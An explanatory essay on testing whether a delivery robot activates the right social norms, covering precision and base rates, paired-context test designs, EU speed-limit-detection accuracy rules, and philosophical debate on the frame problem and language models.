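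Overall accuracy is even less informative. The robot is right in 900 of the 1,000 situations, which is the same score a robot would get if it never activated the norm.

Precision depends on how common the norm is. If the norm applies in a share $\pi$ of situations, and the robot has recall $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

| Situations where the norm applies | Correct activations | Wrong activations | Precision |
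|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Recall, the false-alarm rate and d′ are the same in all three rows. A test where half the situations call for the norm would therefore make the robot look far better than it will be in a building where the norm is rare. To reach 90% precision with the rarest norm in the table, the robot could raise only one false alarm in the 990 situations where the norm doesn't apply. A test where the norm always applies, as in the scenes of *NormAct*, cannot measure false alarms for that norm.

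The tester also sees few cases of a rare norm. If the robot activates a norm in 9 of the 10 situations that call for it, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The tester can stage more of these situations to measure recall, use ordinary working days to measure false alarms and the norm's real frequency, and combine the three numbers in the formula.

Whether 50% precision is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends evaluating a robot in the context where it will work. It mentions a hospital robot bringing a doctor an emergency drug, for which politeness matters less than arriving.

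If a robot misses the norm "let people go through the door first", it cuts somebody off. If it activates the norm wrongly, it waits for a person who is only standing nearby. These consequences are invented examples. The designer might be able to raise the activation threshold, which would reduce both correct and wrong activations but leave d′ at about 2.6.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
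|---|---|---|
| Missed activations | 10 | 41 |
| Spurious activations | 90 | 9 |
| Precision | 50% | 87% |
| Cost for a courier (5 per miss, 1 per needless wait) | 140 | 214 |
| Cost for the emergency robot (1 per miss, 5 per needless wait) | 460 | 86 |

The courier does better with the original threshold, even though half of its activations are wrong, while the emergency robot does better with the higher one, despite missing the norm 41% of the time.

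### Tests that isolate activation

These counts measure how often the robot errs. To find out which errors it tends to make, the tester has to choose situations in which different errors would produce different results.

| Test | Example for the courier | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in two contexts | Announce a parcel in the café and in the library | A norm that is always active (spurious) or never active (missed) |
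| One cue changed at a time | Remove the boardroom's books, then have one person address the others | A norm tied to an irrelevant cue (spurious), or a relevant cue ignored (missed) |
| Reversed house rules | This week, talking is fine in the library and the café is silent | The usual norm activated by habit (spurious), and the local one missed |
| Walk across a boundary | Go from the library to the café and back without a restart | A norm that outlasts its room (stale) |
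| Forbidden act proposed | Ask for a delivery to the far end of the table while slides are on | A missed prohibition |

The tester should score the two contexts as a pair and pass the robot only if it behaves correctly in both. A robot that always whispers, regardless of context, gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

The tester needs to change some cues that should affect the norm and some that shouldn't. Changing one cue at a time can miss norms that depend on a combination, such as the norm against a waiter drinking soda while working. If the tester starts with a customer at leisure and changes only the role or only the activity, the robot never encounters a waiter who is working.

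A robot that answers from habit will be wrong when a rule is reversed. Kim and colleagues reversed one family's holiday customs to test models, but they caution that this doesn't show how the models would do in other households or cultures. The manager should therefore test the robot by reversing some of this building's own rules.

The boundary walk has to be continuous so that one mistake can lead to another. Kim and colleagues' benchmark prevents this because every episode begins with a history in which the robot behaved correctly, whatever it actually did earlier. This does make the episodes comparable. During the walk, the tester should record how many seconds the robot takes to drop the old norm and adopt the new one. Some changes of context should happen without the robot going through a doorway, such as when a meeting breaks up around it.

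To test a prohibition, the tester has to give the robot a reason to break it, because a robot with no reason to cross in front of the screen won't do so whether or not the norm is active. The tester should request a delivery without mentioning the screen, so that the robot has to work out that its route would break the rule. A similar delivery with a free route behind the chairs shows whether the robot is refusing all deliveries during meetings.

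### Testing the norm list and testing conduct

The tester can run most of these tests either by checking the robot's list of active norms or by watching its behavior.

Checking the robot's list of active norms measures activation directly. It is also quick because the tester can present recorded situations without moving the robot. But the robot can get perfect recall by listing every norm it knows, so the tester has to measure precision as well. The list may also have little influence on the robot's plans.

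A robot's conduct is what the people in the building experience, but it depends on more than which norms are active. In one of Kim and colleagues' episodes, a young child, Lily, asks for a blue cup of wine that she thinks is juice. A robot that refuses has probably activated the right norm, but it still fails the episode unless it also moves the cup, because Lily can reach it.

A robot can also behave well by accident. In one of Kim and colleagues' households, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 91.3% of the 150 episodes, but the judge found an appropriate attempt in only 89.3%. At least three episodes therefore passed without an attempt the judge considered appropriate, so either the robot was lucky or the judge was wrong.

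It is best to use both methods on the same situations and to watch the conduct first. If the list is right but the conduct is wrong, the problem is in how the robot weighs the norms or carries them out. If the conduct is right but the norm is missing from the list, the manager shouldn't count on the robot behaving well on a different errand.

### A legal accuracy requirement

European law sets an accuracy requirement for machines that detect which rule applies. New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns the driver or limits the car's speed when the car exceeds it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) distinguishes the "applicable speed limit", the legal maximum, from the "perceived speed limit", the one the system has worked out. This is much like the distinction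 between an applicable norm and an active one.

To gain approval, a system has to meet these thresholds:

- **Distance:** On a test drive of 400 kilometers on public roads, it must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance. It must also reach at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads.
- **Time:** It must determine the limit from a numerical sign no later than 2 seconds after the car passes the sign. Below 20 kilometers per hour, it has 10 meters instead.

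Each type of road must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the drive must be in darkness. The testers can end the drive after 300 kilometers if the score is stable. A separate test uses at least three signs whose positions are not in the car's map, so the car can't get the answer from stored data. This test has the same purpose as reversing the house rules.

The regulation also doesn't count stretches of road where a sign is missing or its position is so ambiguous that a normal driver on the road for the first time would be unsure whether it applied. On those stretches, the system must still tell the driver that the speed limit is unknown and put a question mark beside any assumed limit it shows. A delivery robot could report its doubtful norms in the same way.

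The manufacturer can ask the testers to count excluded stretches that the system got right, and adding only successes can never lower the score. For example, a system that is right on 322 of 360 scored kilometers (89.4%) would fail. If the testers add 25 excluded kilometers on which it was right, it passes with 347 of 385 (90.1%).

The 90% threshold also ignores much of how norms depend on context. The calculation can exclude signs with conditions, such as a time of day or type of weather. Where a country's default limit depends on such conditions, the system may assume the most common case. All errors count equally, so showing 50 in a 30 zone is no worse than showing 30 in a 50 zone. A system that missed twenty 300-meter zones outside schools would lose only 1.5 percentage points over 400 kilometers.

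The threshold applies to detection, and separate tests cover the warnings and speed control. The driver can switch the system off and remains responsible for obeying the limit. Manufacturers must report how much drivers use the system and how often they override it, which is closer to measuring conduct. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the parent regulation, also requires the Commission to evaluate the systems' error rate in real driving. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), the Commission has committed to evaluating that regulation in 2027.

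Measuring by distance can hide errors that occur when the rule changes. Thatcham Research, a British organization that assesses vehicles for insurers, drove three cars for more than 4,500 miles and scored them both by distance and by whether they showed the correct limit each time it changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
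|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the gap between the two measures is large for all three. The MG scored above 90% by distance but got about one change in four wrong, so its errors must have affected fairly short stretches, either because the next change came soon or because the car corrected itself. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance suggested a minimum of 90% by event, which only the BMW would have met.

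Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars also displayed speed limits that don't exist in the United Kingdom, such as 15 and 100 miles per hour. A simple filter could catch these errors, just as a robot could reject any norm that nobody has recorded for its building.

Scoring a delivery robot by the share of time it has the right norms active would have the same problem. If the robot spends ten minutes in each room and takes 30 seconds to switch norms after each doorway, it scores 95% even though it enters every room with the wrong norms.

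Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), from the organization that rates the safety of new cars, awards points for how accurately a car displays the speed limit, measured both by distance and by event. An event is any change in the real limit or the displayed limit, so a car loses accuracy if its display changes for no reason. If the manager scored the courier this way, whispering beside the café's cookbooks would count as an error, even though the robot had not changed rooms.

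## The frame problem and the limits of listing relevant norms in advance

A tester can stage only the situations that somebody thought of, and the robot's store of norms has the same limit, because a designer, a survey or a member of staff supplied the conditions for every norm in it. Philosophers have argued for decades that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a decision. Their argument grew out of a technical puzzle in artificial intelligence, and both are now called the "frame problem".

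### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the technical puzzle in 1969. They wanted a program to work out the effects of actions by logic. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules: painting an object gives it a new color, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose somebody paints a red box blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A program can prove from these rules that the box is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a box changes its color.

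One remedy is to add rules, called frame axioms, that state what each action does not change. Most actions don't change most properties, so $M$ actions and $N$ properties require almost $M \times N$ of these rules. A delivery robot with 20 actions and 500 facts about its floor would need nearly 10,000 rules, such as "announcing a parcel doesn't move the café counter."

A better remedy is a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express a rule with open-ended exceptions, so researchers developed non-monotonic logics that can. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Reiter's rule for how facts persist is part of this work.

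### Dennett's robots

The wider problem is how an agent finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but failed to realize that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

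The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

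The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". With a default rule about what stays the same, R1D1 wouldn't need the proof about the walls, but it still wouldn't know which of the remaining effects to think about. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that fact among all the others in time.

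Adding rules about relevance to a logical system doesn't help either. Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, pointed out that the system would still derive all the useless conclusions, along with statements that they are irrelevant.

### When any fact can matter to a norm

The delivery robot has the same problem with norms. In the café, it should call out a customer's name when it brings an order. One morning the customer is a student whose name is in the news because she is a witness in a trial. Most people who knew this would hand her the cup quietly. Nothing in the café indicates an exception to the norm, and the news matters only because of other things people know, such as that strangers sometimes pester people in the news.

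Fodor argued that anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant to a conclusion, and that none of it can be ruled out in advance. If facts matter in combination, a list of cues has to cover the combinations as well. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

A designer might end each entry with "unless something unusual makes this inappropriate". People rely on such clauses all the time. Dennett retells a puzzle from McCarthy in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A solver suggests using a bridge. When told that bridges aren't allowed, the solver suggests a helicopter, and later objects that the boat might leak. Nobody could exclude every such possibility, so people assume that other things are equal. Dennett notes that the clause is useful because people don't have to specify what the other things are.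 A robot that stores the clause still needs a way to recognize when other things aren't equal.

A better argument for lists is that a norm, by definition, depends on shared demands, and people can't share conditions that none of them has thought of. But the café's customers would probably agree about the student the first time such a case came up. They seem to share an ability to judge new cases, in addition to any conditions they could state.

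### Morality without exceptionless principles

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, connect the frame problem with the question of whether morality consists of principles. Cognitive scientists often describe thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that a programmer could write down. The frame problem has persistently resisted this approach. Horgan and Timmons argue that its lessons about human thought support two claims:

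- General principles without exceptions can't fully capture what people morally ought to do.
- People can master morality without such principles.

The second claim is easier to connect with the frame problem. If people judge what is relevant without exceptionless rules, they could also judge moral cases without them. The first claim is about morality itself and needs a further argument, because exceptionless principles could exist even if nobody has discovered them or uses them in thinking. Horgan and Timmons are fairly cautious about both claims, writing that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for them.

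Moral particularism goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, it is the view that an action is right or wrong because of how its morally relevant features fit together in the particular case, and that principles play no part in making it so. Its main motivation is that principles often have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. For example, the courier shouldn't speak in the library except to answer a reader's question, and during an exam it shouldn't do even that.

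In Jonathan Dancy's version, the same feature can count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another. A pause during a presentation is a reason for the courier to announce its parcel, but it is a reason to stay silent if the people in the boardroom are remembering a colleague who has died.

A store in which each cue has one fixed effect on a norm has trouble when that effect should depend on the other cues. In ACT-R's activation equation, a cue with a given weight adds the same amount to a norm's activation whatever the other cues are. If "pause" activates the permission to speak, it also does so during a pause to remember somebody. The designer can replace "pause" with two combined cues, "pause during a presentation" and "pause to remember somebody", and keep splitting cues this way as new cases come up.

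A defender of principles would say that this is the right response, because the original cue was too coarse and a pause that invites people to speak always counts in favor of speaking. The particularist can reply that nobody has a complete list of what makes a pause inviting. Both sides could therefore agree that the robot needs finer cues but disagree about whether the refinement ever ends.

The argument is also weaker for conventions than for morality. Library staff can decide that the rule about phones has exactly two exceptions, at least on ordinary days. A designer may also want a few prohibitions without exceptions, even if morality contains no such prohibitions. A rule that the robot never records in a bathroom might give the wrong result once in ten years, but people can rely on it, and the robot can't reason its way to an exception.

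### Frames, scripts and the regress of contexts

One reply to the frame problem is that an agent doesn't search everything it knows, because it recognizes the kind of situation it is in. Minsky's "frames" (unrelated to frame axioms) and Roger Schank's "scripts" are stored stereotypes of familiar situations. Dennett says they rest on the hope that life's experiences are variations on a manageable number of themes. An agent with a good stock of stereotypes would look for certain features, assume the rest are normal, and watch for anything unexpected. Context-first activation applies this idea to norms.

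Dennett accepts that such systems often behave well, but he describes them as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems the agent is likely to meet. When something unexpected happens, the systems usually can't recover from their mistakes, and a designer has to add a provision for that case. People use stereotypes too, but they create their own and have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the first step, choosing the stereotype. A robot recognizes a library by features such as bookshelves, but first it has to know which features matter. If it needs a broader context to know that, it has to recognize that context by its features too, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

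In practice the regress can stop early. A robot can use its position on a map or the entries in a calendar without judging whether they are relevant, because the designer has already decided that they are. Malle and colleagues' combined procedure also avoids a strict regress, because it starts from a few conspicuous features and uses the norms and the context to correct each other.

This answers the claim that the robot could never begin. Dreyfus could still say that the designer decided which norms were relevant, and that this decision holds only while the building stays as the designer knew it. If the library moves its shelves to the café for a month, somebody has to decide again.

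### Doing without the choice of a context

Feature-first activation doesn't require choosing a stereotype, so the regress doesn't arise in the same form. The approach resembles that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots respond directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus partly approved of Brooks's robots, but he thought they avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded only to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and not to changes in what those features mean. The library reception fits his criticism because the shelves still activate the norm about volume.

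Dreyfus thought the underlying mistake was to assume that stored representations guide intelligent behavior. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces Dreyfus's view to the tradition of Martin Heidegger. On this view, a skilled person mostly responds to a situation without consulting a description of it. Dreyfus wrote, in a passage quoted by Physics World, that an AI built along these lines "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur".

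Dreyfus looked to Walter Freeman's brain research for a model of how this might work. In Freeman's account, past experience leaves stable patterns of brain activity that sort possible responses, so a system built this way would have no list of relevant facts to search. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dreyfus doesn't explain how a person works out what is relevant when routine fails. A designer would also have trouble finding a wrong norm in such a system, and more trouble correcting it.

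### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, offer a reply that still relies on computation. They call the design of Dennett's robot absurd because the robot considers implications one after another. In their alternative, many specialized processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others.

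Suppose the courier has such a design. When it picks up the student's order, her name goes out to every process. A process that follows the news recognizes the name and competes for the workspace. Its warning then reaches the process that plans announcements, and the courier delivers the cup quietly. Nobody had to link the café's norm to the news, and no central program had to search the news for anything relevant to the coffee order.

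Shanahan and Baars also challenge Fodor's claim that a person's beliefs are too many to search. The size of a store isn't enough to make a search slow. In a sorted tree, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of items:

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 20, \qquad \log_2(1{,}000{,}000{,}000) \approx 30$$

A robot could therefore find one norm among a million in about 20 steps, if it knows what to look for. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of an internet search for "banana" and "mandolin", which takes a fraction of a second. The user has already worked out that bananas and mandolins matter, so the search engine doesn't have to.

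Shanahan and Baars acknowledge a harder case, in which a relevant conclusion follows from several stored facts, none of which looks relevant by itself. They set it aside because people also miss many such conclusions, and the puzzle is how people select relevant information as well as they do.

The competition is the main difficulty for their reply. The news process might recognize half the names in the queue, because one customer won a chess tournament and another shares a surname with a senator. It should compete strongly when it recognizes the student's name and hardly at all when it recognizes the others. Setting that strength requires judging relevance, and the architecture does not specify how each process does this. The process could learn it from people's reactions, but then the solution would depend on the learning as well as the workspace.

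### A robot with only one floor

A designer may not need a general solution to the frame problem. Dennett mentions Shakey, an early mobile robot at the research institute SRI, whose surroundings were so bare that it could consider every frame axiom. Critics treat such toy worlds as cheating, and they probably are cheating if the goal is to explain human intelligence. But according to the encyclopedia, the philosophers' objections don't apply to people who only want to build useful programs. On this view, a delivery robot that works on one floor needs only the norms of three rooms and a way to ask for help.

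The floor isn't a toy world, though, because people arrive with circumstances from outside it. If one visit in 500 involves a relevant fact that nobody listed, a robot that makes 40 visits a day will meet one about every 12 or 13 days. Restricting the robot to one floor makes these cases rarer, but it doesn't help the robot recognize them.

Asking for help covers only the cases the robot notices. Dennett suggests aiming, at minimum, for a robot that is surprised when things aren't as it expected. If the people in the boardroom suddenly fall silent and bow their heads, a courier that expects a discussion can notice something unusual and wait. But the student in the café does nothing unexpected. The robot has a name, an order and a norm that fits, so it has no reason to ask.

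### One problem or several?

Some philosophers doubt that all these difficulties belong together. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, writes that the term now covers objections to computational models of the mind that are "merely superficially related". Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, argues that these "relevance problems" are no reason to reject the view that reasoning is computation over symbols. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, also describes a set of related problems, but thinks Samuels's analysis doesn't go deep enough.

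Separating the problems makes the disagreement easier to follow.

| Problem | Example for the courier | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what an action leaves unchanged | Delivering a coffee doesn't end the meeting | Largely solved |
| Limiting the search | Finding the norms about phones among several hundred | Indexes and parallel processes help |
| Selecting the right facts | Connecting a customer's name with the morning news | Open |

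Many of the replies work for the second problem but not the third. Chow makes this criticism of heuristics, the shortcuts that some philosophers offer as a solution. A robot that considers only the five nearest objects uses a very fast heuristic, but the facts it considers may be useless. Fodor made the same complaint about appeals to human limits. People consider only some of what they know, but that doesn't explain how they consider mostly the right things.

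Chow argues that people don't fully solve the selection problem either, but do well enough because their minds are highly organized. If that is right, the courier robot only needs to find about as many of the relevant facts as a considerate person in the same job would. A designer can work toward that by organizing the robot's memory well.

### Have language models solved it?

Large language models are new evidence in this old dispute, because they often respond sensibly to situations that no designer listed. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on the frame problem. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and train delays. A user wants to go to the library, and the model must say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. Then the path near the café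 closes and the user asks to continue to a museum by train, which makes the train delays relevant.

Each model answered five times, and Oka scored the answers on six criteria. Several of the commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities the problem requires.

The change of plan is useful in the test because it makes an irrelevant fact relevant. But the prompt lists all ten facts and asks which matter, and R2D1 could have passed with a list that short. The test shows that the models can sort facts once somebody has picked out a few and asked which are relevant.

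Other writers think the problem remains. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a "prediction frame problem" in which language models can't keep learning as they go, so they remain tied to their training data, while the contexts in which people use words are endless. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) treats the frame problem as unsolved in AI and proposes that systems learn what is relevant by acting in an environment and getting feedback. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) mentions that models get distracted and emphasize irrelevant details, which is the opposite failure to overlooking a fact.

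The claim about training data is too strong if it means that models can't use anything new. For example, current models can follow reversed household customs, but only if the prompt states them, and the models would not keep them afterwards.

There is a good case that language models have weakened the frame problem. A transformer, the usual design for these models, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with others in the text and weights them by their relevance in that context. If it compares each token with itself and those before it, a prompt of 2,000 tokens requires about two million comparisons in each round. This is close to checking everything, which Dennett's robots could not do in time. Modern hardware makes most of these comparisons in parallel, as Shanahan and Baars would recommend. Knowledge from training also affects the answer without the model having to check it fact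 by fact.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) may support the same conclusion. It reports a match in how much effort people and models spend on inferring explanations, a kind of reasoning in which, as Fodor emphasized, almost any fact could matter. A model whose effort resembles a person's is less likely to spend time on irrelevant facts such as the color of the walls, but it could still consider different facts from a person who works equally hard on the same question.

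Using a language model can also hide the problem by moving it outside the model. The model compares only what is in the prompt, and for the courier, that depends on the camera's position, the program that retrieves norms, and whoever wrote the instructions. If the morning news isn't in the prompt, the model could connect the student's name with the trial only by running a search, and an ordinary coffee order gives it no reason to. The *NormAct* results fit this, since a written description of the relevant facts helped Gemini even though it already had an image of the scene.

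The evidence so far suggests that models have weakened the frame problem rather than solved it. They can handle many unlisted exceptions when given the relevant facts, but published tests provide much less evidence about whether they find those facts unprompted. A designer could test this by asking staff for the oddest exceptions they remember and staging each one among ordinary details, without asking the robot what matters. Each case would need a counterpart in which the odd fact is harmless, so that a robot can't pass by treating everything unusual as important.

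People should take the same test, because they would miss some of the exceptions too. Dennett observes that people often overlook obstacles they could have foreseen, but get by partly by checking their progress as they go. A courier that didn't foresee the trouble with the student's name could still stop calling it when she shakes her head.
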